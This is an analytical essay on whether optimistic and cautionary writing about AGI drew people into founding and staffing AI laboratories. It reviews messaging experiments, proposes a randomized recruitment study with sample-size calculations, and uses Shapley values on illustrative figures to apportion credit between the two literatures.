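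This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the book. That is doubtful if a lecturer chose the book because the students were already excited about AGI. It would help if something unrelated to their interest determined who read it, such as a translation's release date. But many people who might go into AI know English and could have read the original.

Researchers might also compare how many computing graduates from each university went on to AGI laboratories, since university groups for effective altruists spread Bostrom's ideas and differ greatly in strength. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40% to 55% of the credit that respondents gave to all effective altruist groups, including those outside universities. The groups at Princeton and MIT received little, though computing students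 there hear the same technical news.

MIT also shows how a comparison between universities could mislead. According to Open Philanthropy, about 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which both have nearly three times as many undergraduates. MIT therefore had at least twice as many respondents per undergraduate, even though its student group was weak. Its students may be more technical, or they may have found the ideas online, and either explanation would make the comparison harder to interpret. The comparison would also reveal little about Kurzweil, whose readers did not need a student society to find him.

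Researchers would also need to follow about 6,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 22 and 30 entrants per thousand by the usual statistical standard. A study of that size is feasible for people who take jobs at the laboratories, of whom there are now thousands, but impossible for the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who number a few dozen at most.

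## Experiments on optimistic and cautionary messages

Many people who have read Bostrom have also read Kurzweil, and people choose their own books, perhaps because AI already excites them. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning what people read. Large enough groups will be alike on average in age, training, enthusiasm and the technical news they have heard. Any later difference between them then comes from either the text or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. In the formula a + bB + cT, random assignment makes T the same on average in every group, so the comparison isolates b, the effect of the reading.

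Experiments also let researchers separate messages that writers usually combine. Good mentioned utopia and extermination in the same sentence, but an experimenter can describe utopia to one group, extermination to another and both to a third.

Without random assignment, researchers can only observe how an audience's views change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, reports a survey of people before and after a book talk at Harvard. The attendees had chosen to come, and the survey does not show how they would have answered after a talk in praise of AI.

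### Whether warnings make AI seem powerful

Torres's argument requires warnings to convince people that AGI is possible and enormously powerful, even if those people ignore the warnings' advice. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested something close to this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three trials in 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American, on Prolific, a paid survey website. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, the second's described its present harms, and the third's praised its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different things about AI in prose of similar quality.

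The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and by 0.25 in the third, about the same as if one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third trial, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and if all of them were false, three or four would probably still pass the usual 5% test by chance.

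So warnings probably do make people rate AI as somewhat more able to destroy things, but people could believe this without thinking that AI would enrich whoever built it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about AI's benefits and, in the second trial, its power in general. But their article is about whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms (they found no consistent evidence that it does), and it doesn't estimate how the warnings affected either of those answers. They do report that participants thought AI more likely to bring benefits than a catastrophe, so by 2024 the public hardly needed warnings to learn that AI might be a prize.

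Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, looked more directly at belief in AI's abilities. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about severe risks. According to one extract, AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", a claim about power as much as danger.

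Hou and colleagues report that people thought worse of AI's effect on society after reading the packet. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't. Participants also had less faith in safety testing, though this result is less secure because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading.

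Participants answered six questions about whether AI would match or replace human doctors, teachers and other experts, and whether people would want it to. Their combined answers were seven times more likely if the packet had no effect than if it had one. This counts against the idea that a warning advertises AI's abilities, but the evidence is weak. The group was small, Hou and colleagues did not compare it with people who had read something else, and the combined score mixes what people expect with what they would like. Results on the individual questions about whether AI would equal doctors and teachers were inconclusive.

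### Promise and warning in one experiment

The experiment closest to the dispute between Torres and the optimists' critics is about jobs, not AGI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one included both predictions and both promises.

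These are nearly the four groups needed to test the effect of presenting a promise and a warning together. If the two messages don't affect each other, the balanced statement's effect should be about the sum of the other two statements' effects. Battiston and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their figures allow it. The table gives the change each statement caused, in percentage points, compared with people who read none.

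| Response | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Sum of the two | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +4.0 |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9 | +12.1 | +9.2 | +5.5 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | No clear effect | About +8 | +2.9 |
| Favours tax credits for innovation | +3.3 | No clear effect | About +3 | +3.6 |
| Would sign a pro-AI petition | −1.3 | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.4 |

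The effects of the two messages added up on whether politicians should intervene, but each message weakened the other's effect on the arguments people gave. This was partly because respondents wrote down only two arguments, so a worry about jobs left less room for a point in favour of markets. The balanced statement was also no longer than the others, at three paragraphs, so it had less space for each message.

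Support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation is the closest measure of wanting to speed AI up. The balanced statement, which added a warning to the promise of AI, affected this support as much as the optimistic one did. This is weak evidence for Torres's view that people keep the promise and drop the warning. But the balanced statement also included a politician's pledge to promote AI, and readers may have been responding to that.

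The optimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign the pro-AI petition, which 12% of the control group said they would sign. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, they found no remaining effect of any statement on the policies people wanted. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The researchers could not link the signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment shows only how each statement affected people's intentions.

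### Outcomes nobody measured

Most experiments on warnings measure worry and support for regulation, because the people who run them tend to want more of one or both. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes Johanna's master's project at Oxford, in which she divided 1,200 Americans between a control group and three articles about catastrophic AI, one fearful, one hopeful and one that moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised the share who rated the risk as extremely high from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator.

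The hopeful article was still a warning, not a test of optimist writing, because its hope was that people could reduce the risk. It did not describe AGI as something worth having. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI's dangers or talk to someone about them. This is the most relevant result for recruitment, since a future safety researcher and a future founder might both start that way. Johanna advises caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

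Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings would move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst. The study had no optimistic messages and no control group that read nothing, so it shows which warnings people found most compelling but not whether any of them changes what people do. If warnings about extinction don't move most people, they probably don't excite many of them either.

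Research on American and Dutch audiences has partly tested Cowen's claim that talk of doom hands AI to the national security establishment. According to *Paper Summary*, a post about the research, media items about extinction from AI made people more aware of the danger but no more likely to support military involvement in developing AI. This is evidence about public opinion, but Cowen was writing about officials, who can act without public demand.

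In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed AI experts, people who could build AGI. He randomly assigned them to read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's essay, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a small or moderate effect.

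Field also asked when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". An experiment on recruitment should ask this question, but he reports only how the answers relate to other beliefs, not whether the reading changed them. Experts who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. That fits the idea that a warning attracts only people who think the danger is manageable, but it doesn't show which belief came first.

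None of these experiments measured whether a message made anyone want to work on AGI, invest in it or speed it up, and none varied whether the text described a race. Aschenbrenner's essay comes closest, because it warns about superintelligence and also urges America to reach it before China. But Field's experts read it as one passage, so the results can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, argues that American politicians use the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". The paper shows that politicians find the argument useful, but not whether it persuades engineers, which an experiment could test.

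### The experiment that is missing

An experiment on the recruiting effect would need four groups. Everyone would read the same short explanation of what AGI is. One group would then read about its promised benefits, another about its dangers, a third about both, and the last about neither. A neutral passage of the same length, perhaps on the history of computing, would replace each missing message. Each message would therefore appear in full whenever it was used, which would avoid the problem with Battiston's balanced statement. All four texts should carry the same expert's name. Johanna's readers found her fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, and a difference in credibility could be mistaken for a difference between the effects of fear and hope.

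The readers should be people who might join an AGI laboratory, such as final-year computing students. The researchers should record what these readers do, since so few of the people who promised to sign a petition signed one. For example, they could show the students real vacancies with similar pay at AGI laboratories, safety institutes and ordinary software firms, and count their applications over the next few months. The list should include safety jobs because a warning might lead people to apply for those instead of jobs at the laboratories. The researchers could also give each student $100 to divide between cash, shares in companies that are building AGI and shares in other companies. To save money, they could carry out the choices of one student in ten, picked at random, as long as they told all the students beforehand that their choices might be carried out.

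Suppose that 5% of students who have not read about the prize apply to an AGI laboratory, and that reading about it raises this to 7%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. In a standard formula, these choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed with the prize message, and again without it, is

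(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)²

This comes to about 2,200, or 4,400 in all, with 1,100 in each of the four groups. The same 4,400 people can also be used to test the effect of the danger message, because only half of them read it.

The dispute between Torres and the optimists' critics is partly about whether a warning changes how strongly the prize attracts people, which is harder to measure. Statisticians call this change an interaction. To calculate it, the researchers would measure how much the prize message raises applications among people who have read the warning, then subtract the increase among people who have not. If the prize message adds four points with the warning and two without it, the interaction is plus two.

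An interaction of two points takes about four times as many people to detect as a simple rise of two points. The researchers have to measure the effect of the prize separately in each half of the sample, which doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The experiment would therefore need about 17,600 people, more than Battiston and colleagues recruited in three countries. An interaction of one point, which seems at least as likely, would need about 70,000.

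### Reading the four groups

The table shows five invented results, as the percentage of each group who apply to an AGI laboratory.

| What the warning does | Neither | Prize only | Danger only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Puts some people off, whatever else they read | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds to the lure of the prize | 5 | 7 | 5 | 9 | +2 |
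| Cancels the lure of the prize | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Attracts people just as the prize does | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | −2 |

A positive interaction would support Torres, because it would mean that people who already find AGI attractive are more drawn to it when they also hear that it is dangerous. Perhaps the danger makes the prize more believable or the work seem more important.

A negative interaction could mean either that the warning made the promise less appealing, as intended, or that the warning had already made AGI attractive, so the promise had nothing left to add. The bottom row shows the second case. Among people who read only about the danger, 5% apply in the first case and 7% in the second. Reporting only the interaction would hide this difference.

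Mentioning a race to build AGI in some of the texts would test whether the idea that "someone else will get there first" turns a warning into a reason to build, but it would double the number of groups to eight. A smaller experiment could drop the interactions and compare a warning that mentions a rival with one that doesn't. This would again take about 4,400 people if the expected rise were from 5% to 7%.

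### What it could not show

Even with 17,600 students, the experiment would probably not include a future founder of an AGI laboratory, because founders are so rare. There is also good reason to doubt that founders respond to messages as other people do. Trippenbach and colleagues found that talk of extinction moves the public least, but they remark that it did move them and their colleagues in AI safety, and they suggest that such people are unusual. The experiment could find an average effect of zero even if a message had a very large effect on one student in ten thousand, and that student might matter more than all the others.

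A page of text is also a weak substitute for a book. Legg had spent about ten years reading and arguing about AGI when he co-founded DeepMind. Battiston's statements had no detectable effect on people's views after two months. If a short message had no effect, a sceptic could reasonably say that the experiment hadn't tested long exposure to these ideas, and experimenters can't assign people to spend ten years in a community of transhumanists.

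Timing is also a problem, because students who take part now have already heard many times that AGI could cure diseases and that it could kill everyone. Even the group that reads neither message has been exposed to the ideas of Kurzweil and Bostrom. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more message. That would be useful to anyone deciding whether to publish a warning today, but the effect might differ greatly from that of *Superintelligence* in 2014, when these ideas were new to most of its readers.

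More applications may not mean more recruits, either. If a laboratory has 500 vacancies and a message raises the number of applicants from 5,000 to 7,000, the laboratory still hires 500 people, though they may be better ones. Tallinn used the same reasoning when he hoped that his money would only displace someone else's. A message adds to the number of people building AGI only if laboratories would otherwise have left posts empty, or if the extra interest helps them raise money and create more posts. An experiment with random assignment could therefore show that a text changes what its readers do, even if the total number of people building AGI stays the same.

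## Whether the laboratories would have been founded without one of the two literatures

Anyone judging how much Kurzweil's books or Yudkowsky's essays contributed to the founding of the laboratories has to imagine the years before DeepMind without them, and much of the disagreement comes from people imagining those years differently.

### An insider's doubts

Oliver Habryka, the insider Tyler Cowen quoted on the founding of the laboratories, runs LessWrong. In early 2023, he and his colleague Ben Pace decided to close a Berkeley office that 500 or 600 people had used, many of them working on AI risk. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace 2023) contains the messages in which they explained the decision to the people who worked there.

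Habryka wrote that ideas about alignment (getting AI to do what people want), along with the effective altruism and rationality communities, played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without the three laboratories, though he was quite uncertain. He also thought his community had brought AGI considerably closer.

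In an earlier note, from October 2022, Habryka described a mechanism much like the one Torres proposes. He thought that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to excite people about AGI and interest them in racing towards it. Learning about the risk did not seem to have made them hesitate. He also thought that people who worried about AGI had made a very substantial share of the progress towards it.

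Habryka's testimony deserves more weight than most because he had spent almost a decade building the community and was casting doubt on his own work. He admitted that some of his gloom might come from watching the community become more professional and less to his taste. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange also shook his trust in effective altruism, but it happened after the October note and so can't explain it.

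Habryka also offered a rival explanation, that his community attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and who might be good at building AGI whatever they had read. He thought this somewhat less likely but did not say why. Someone in the discussion listed seven researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Sutskever and Hassabis. The list is convincing about the researchers, but it is weaker evidence that the laboratories would have been founded. Sutskever would surely have gone on training neural networks, but he might have done it at Google.

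Habryka's claim also covers much more than writing, including friendships, introductions and technical research. He suspected, for instance, that safety researchers had made AI much easier to sell by working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He may be right, but that would be an effect of research and would not depend on anyone reading a warning. Another reader wanted more evidence about OpenAI in particular. This reader wrote that effective altruists had held events where the key people talked, which does not come close to showing that OpenAI would not exist without them.

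Eight days after Habryka's January message, Altman posted his remark about Yudkowsky. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The help to DeepMind was the introduction to Thiel, so at most two of these three credits concern Yudkowsky's ideas. Altman was also teasing a critic, and Habryka's more careful claim is better to test.

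### Months or decades

One commenter who had heard Habryka speak thought he was saying that his community had brought AGI forward by more than a decade, and asked him if that was right. Habryka replied that a decade on average seemed extreme, and put the chance of a speed-up that large at about 3%. Another participant estimated five years and was very angry about it. A third had thought the usual estimate was ten to forty years, and was not sure that getting five years back would be worth losing all of LessWrong's work explaining the alignment problem.

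The commenter who asked the question argued for less than four years. In this view, people worried about AGI might well have started serious work on it ten years early, but an early start does not bring the finish forward by as much. Video games would still have created a market for powerful graphics cards, which can also train neural networks. As the cards got cheaper, more people could have tried training a large model as a hobby, until one of them had a result good enough to show investors. These later developers would have had much better hardware than the pioneers and could have made the same progress faster.

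This argument depends on what held AI back. Cheap chips help researchers try many designs to see which work. They help less if each discovery depends on the one before it, because a latecomer still has to make the discoveries in order. The commenter granted this, and thought that progress so far had come mostly from trying things and from designs that new hardware made practical. Someone who thinks it came mostly from discoveries that built on each other should expect the early start to have saved more time.

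### Believers and the market

In another LessWrong discussion, about whether the AGI companies should shut down, a commenter argued that belief rather than profit drove the early push towards AGI. The founders of the three laboratories, the commenter said, began when AGI was an embarrassing goal that offered investors no quick return. In the commenter's view, without these founders, companies would have made money from narrower kinds of AI and reached AGI by a roundabout route, perhaps a few decades later.

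This commenter also held that most or all of the founders had accepted the worries about AI risk discussed on LessWrong. That fits Legg, Musk and Altman better than Hassabis, whose ambition seems to have come from elsewhere. But the argument requires only that the founders believed AGI was possible and important. They could have got that belief from Kurzweil as well as from Bostrom, so the argument is better evidence that some writing mattered than that warnings about risk did.

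One reply compared the laboratories to inventions. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office just ahead of a rival, and if others are close behind every famous inventor, removing one person changes little. The commenter answered that an AGI laboratory is more like the Manhattan Project than the telephone, because it needs talented people, a great deal of money and leaders who want something outlandish, all in one place, and the absence of any of these is enough to stop it.

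OpenAI's 2024 release of o1, a model that reasons at length before it replies, supports this answer. According to another commenter, many researchers had been trying similar methods, but other companies put serious resources into them only after OpenAI showed that they worked. That commenter guessed that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all stopped, AGI would come five to ten years later.

The case that founding a laboratory took believers is stronger for 2010 than for the years since ChatGPT. By 2025 Zuckerberg was paying enormous sums to recruit people to build superintelligence. But others had already shown that it might be possible, so we can't infer from his spending whether Facebook would have gone first.

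### A world that never took AGI seriously

In 2025 David Manheim, who works on AI risk, published an imaginary history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. In this history, Hinton and Russell never start to worry about AI, nobody outside science fiction takes AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

In Manheim's world, neural networks still improve, but companies buy the chips for them years later than they really did. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese firms do most of the research. The transformer comes out of work on translation, and in 2021 cloud companies begin to sell language models as a dull service for processing text. Hardly anyone tries to make the models much bigger until the mid-2020s, when the method turns out to work. By then hardware is so cheap that a model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars, instead of a hundred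 million or more. By 2028 this world has nearly caught up with AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, but researchers have done almost no work on safety.

Manheim says plainly that his story is not evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that, without the warnings, people would have had more time to make AI safe. He gives the risk writers as much influence on the founding of the laboratories as Torres does, but in his story the danger arrives at about the same time and people are less prepared.

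A commenter replying to the story disputes how much would have changed, guessing that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them would have been six months to a year behind ours by 2025, with different people in charge and less talk of doom. Introductory philosophy courses already discussed thinking machines, Deep Blue's chess victory had been a major cultural event, and most technical people knew about Moore's law. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were publishing dates for when computers would overtake us. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky sped things up by introducing particular founders to particular funders, but many others were looking for the same kind of opportunity, and some of them would have found it a little later or made less of it.

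Manheim answered that people who argue like this aren't taking the exercise seriously, because they assume that technology will arrive on schedule whatever anyone does. His example was solar power, which he said people abandoned for a couple of decades in the 1970s and 1980s. Solar power did come back, so the example is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent loss. Manheim also doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the field.

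The assumption he was attacking is common among the builders of AI. In a position paper, AlgorithmWatch observes that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI as inevitable, and quotes Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build it. These people have a reason to find the belief attractive, because if AGI is inevitable, nobody is to blame for building it.

Manheim and his critic also considered different counterfactuals. Manheim imagined a world without anyone who thought AGI was a serious prospect, which would exclude Kurzweil's readers too. The critic imagined a world without only the risk writers, and used Kurzweil to explain why little would change. Both could be right, because with neither literature there might have been no AGI laboratories, while with only the optimists there might have been several.

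### Four worlds with invented figures

Suppose we knew the chance that somebody founds a particular laboratory by a particular year in each of four different worlds. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| | No optimist writing | Optimist writing |
|---|---|---|
| **No risk writing** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Risk writing** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Removing risk writing from our world, which has both literatures, lowers the chance that the laboratories are founded by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5. Adding it to a world with neither raises the chance by 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4. Torres could use the larger figure and Torres's critics the smaller one and still agree on every number in the table. Similarly, removing optimist writing from our world lowers the chance by 0.2, while adding it to the world with neither raises it by 0.3.

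The recruiting effect is the difference between our world and one that lacks a piece of writing, so the smaller figures, 0.1 and 0.2, apply. These add up to 0.3, but the two literatures together raised the chance by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. Neither recruiting effect includes the remaining 0.1.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide all the credit for a result among its contributors. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it for deciding how much good each of several people has done. To calculate it, we add the literatures one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one adds.

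If the optimists are counted first, they add 0.3 and the risk writers add another 0.1. If the risk writers are counted first, they add 0.2 and the optimists add another 0.2. Averaged over the two orders, the optimists add 0.25 and the risk writers 0.15, or 0.4 together. The other 0.2 would have been there without either, because of chess, Turing, the hope of profit and everything else.

With only two causes, the difference between their shares of credit always equals the difference between the laboratory's probabilities in the two worlds that contain just one of them. Here 0.25 minus 0.15 is 0.1, and so is 0.5 minus 0.4. Which literature deserves more credit therefore depends entirely on two worlds that nobody has seen, and not on how likely the laboratory was in our own.

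### How both causes can seem to do nothing

The left-over 0.1 is a mild case of overdetermination. In a complete case, either literature alone would have given the laboratory its full chance of 0.6. Removing only the risk writers or only the optimists would then change nothing, because the other group would have been enough, but removing both would cut the chance from 0.6 to 0.2. A defender of either group could therefore show that its writing made no difference, even though the two groups together would have tripled the chance.

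Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. If either had not lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither made a difference to whether it was invented. The averaging method gives each half the credit. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and release it publicly, when one release is enough to do all the damage. The other nine would have done the harm anyway, so no single person made a difference, and the method gives each a tenth of the blame.

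The blogger who replied to Torres argued that enthusiasts would have raced to build AGI even without the doomers. In the table, this means that the chance with optimists alone is as high as the chance with both. If so, the warnings had no recruiting effect, but under the averaging method they could still get some of the credit or blame. For example, if the chance were 0.6 in both of those cases and 0.4 with risk writers alone, the risk writers' share would be 0.1.

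A share of credit is therefore a poor guide for someone deciding what to do. One critic of Sempere's proposal described a bystander who pushes the paramedics aside to give first aid himself. The averaging method gives him some credit because he could have saved the patient if he had been alone, even though he helped nobody and might have done harm. A writer deciding whether to publish another warning should likewise ask what would happen without it. The average is more useful to historians dividing up responsibility for past events.

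### When one literature descends from the other

Averaging treats the two orders as equally good descriptions of what might have happened. Sempere expected this to be the most controversial property of the method, and it is hard to accept for AGI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both started out among the transhumanists, so without optimist writing there might have been no risk writers of their kind. In that case, the 0.4 in the table would describe a world that could never have existed.

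Researchers who use Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions have met the same difficulty. They divide a prediction among the facts that went into it, such as a borrower's age and income. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that most algorithms for this treat the facts as independent, and so give weight to combinations that may be impossible.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) offers the remedy of counting only the orders that fit what is known about causes. If optimist writing has to come first, it gets 0.3 and risk writing gets 0.1. But the method also allows the opposite order, with effects before their causes, which gives each literature 0.2. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains that the ordinary method divides a shared contribution equally, while the asymmetric one lets the user prefer either root causes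 or immediate ones. So we can't use the mathematics to decide whether to blame the people who started an idea or the people who delivered it.

If risk writing could not exist without optimist writing, the optimists can also be given more credit. Removing them would remove the risk writers too, and lower the chance that the laboratories were founded from 0.6 to 0.2, a loss of 0.4. The table shows all the results so far.

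| Method | Optimist writing | Risk writing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each from our world | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average over both orders | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Optimists always first | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Risk writers always first | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remove optimists, and risk writers with them | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last row gives the optimists too much credit. By the same reasoning, Good would deserve the credit for everything Vinge's readers did, and Turing perhaps for everything since. The reasoning also holds only if nobody else would have written the warnings, which is doubtful, since Turing and Gubrud both gave warnings without belonging to the circle of optimists.

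Let p be the chance that other people would have produced a comparable risk literature in a world without the optimists. The chance that the laboratory is founded in that world is 0.4p + 0.2(1 − p). If p is a quarter, removing the optimists lowers the chance of founding by 0.35, to 0.25.

The right value of p probably differs from one laboratory to another. Cowen argued on Marginal Revolution that without progress in AI there is no real interest in funding AI safety. If he is right, a risk literature without transhumanist roots would probably have appeared only after neural networks began to impress people, in 2012 or later. That would have been too late to influence the founding of DeepMind, but perhaps not that of OpenAI.

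The figures also depend on who counts as a risk writer. Counting Bostrom's paperclip paper as a warning, despite its advice to build, would lower the 0.5 and raise the 0.4.

### Bringing a laboratory forward, causing it and changing it

Any estimate of the chance that somebody founds a laboratory needs a date. Suppose, again with invented figures, that somebody able to build an AGI laboratory has a 10% chance of starting one each year in a world without warnings, and a 20% chance in a world with them. After five years, the chance that a laboratory exists is 41% without the warnings and 67% with them. After twenty years it is 88% and 99%, and after thirty the gap is about four points. The average wait for the laboratory is ten years without the warnings and five with them.

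In this example, the warnings mainly brought the laboratory forward by five years. Someone comparing the two worlds in the fifth year would say that the warnings had a large part in causing the laboratory, while someone comparing them in the thirtieth would say that it was coming anyway, and both would be right. The difference may still matter a great deal if those five years would have gone into learning how to control AGI. Habryka and his readers also argued about years gained or lost, and none of them claimed that AGI would never have come.

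One founding can also lead to others. Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because Google owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If Thiel had not invested in 2010 and DeepMind had started in 2014, Altman might have had no rival to write to Musk about in 2015. If the introduction to Thiel raised the probability of DeepMind's founding by 0.3, and DeepMind's existence raised the probability of OpenAI's by 0.5, then the introduction raised the probability of OpenAI's founding by 0.15, even if OpenAI's founders had never heard of it. A table filled in for OpenAI alone would omit this indirect effect.

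Warnings may also have changed what the laboratories were like without changing whether they existed. Hassabis asked the companies bidding for DeepMind to accept independent oversight of any AGI, and OpenAI began as a charity. In Manheim's history, companies sell language models with no safeguards and leave customers to deal with what the models write. The commenter who argued for a speed-up of less than four years thought the world had in effect given up a few years in exchange for several leading laboratories that at least claimed to care about safety, and could not confidently call this a bad trade. Habryka leaned towards calling it bad, but he was also uncertain.

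Changing a laboratory's character can lead to recruitment, though the change does not by itself count towards the recruiting effect. Sutskever turned down much higher pay to join OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's early staff were effective altruists who might never have applied to an ordinary technology company. If a promise of safety attracted them, the warnings helped to staff even laboratories they had not helped to found.

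### What would change each of the four figures

The figure for a world with neither literature, 0.2 in the example, should rise with every founder who got the idea elsewhere, as Hassabis did from Hofstadter and Brockman from Turing. It should also rise if internal plans from Google Brain, Google's own neural-network group, show that people there were aiming at general intelligence before Google bought DeepMind and without having read either literature. Altman's recollection that pursuing AGI could ruin a career in 2014 is a reason to lower the figure, because it suggests that ordinary researchers avoided the goal unless something had persuaded them it was worth the embarrassment.

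The late 1990s provide little evidence about what optimists would have done on their own, though Kurzweil was already popular and few people were writing warnings. Goertzel started Webmind in those years and it failed, but nobody could have built AGI on the computers of the time, so this hardly lowers the figure of 0.5. Letters from 2009 and 2010 would be more useful. The figure should go up if they show that Hassabis had another way to reach Thiel, or other enthusiasts ready to invest, and down if they show that Legg told his friends he wanted a company mainly because nobody was preparing to make AGI safe.

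The closest thing to evidence about a world with only risk writers comes from people who met the warnings first, as Tallinn and perhaps Musk did. A researcher could find people who read *Superintelligence* without having read Kurzweil or heard much about AGI, and count how many went on to try to build AGI, went into safety research, or did neither. If almost none tried to build it, the estimate of 0.4 would be much too high. The test would still be imperfect, because anyone who reads Bostrom also learns how large the prize might be.

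The laboratories' existence shows only that their chance of being founded in our own world was above zero. Historians would need to study the attempts that failed to learn whether that chance was nearer 0.6 or 0.1. Between 2005 and 2015, other people with talents and reading similar to the founders' must have asked investors to fund AGI, and Thiel's firm probably still has some of their proposals. If there were dozens of attempts and only DeepMind was funded, the estimate should be lower. Mallaby's report that Hassabis had no plan B already suggests a lower estimate.

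If somebody found a notebook from the 1990s in which Hassabis had planned DeepMind in detail and listed the investors he would approach, the estimated chance that DeepMind would be founded would rise in every world, most of all in the world with neither literature. The four figures would then be closer together, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky would together deserve less credit.
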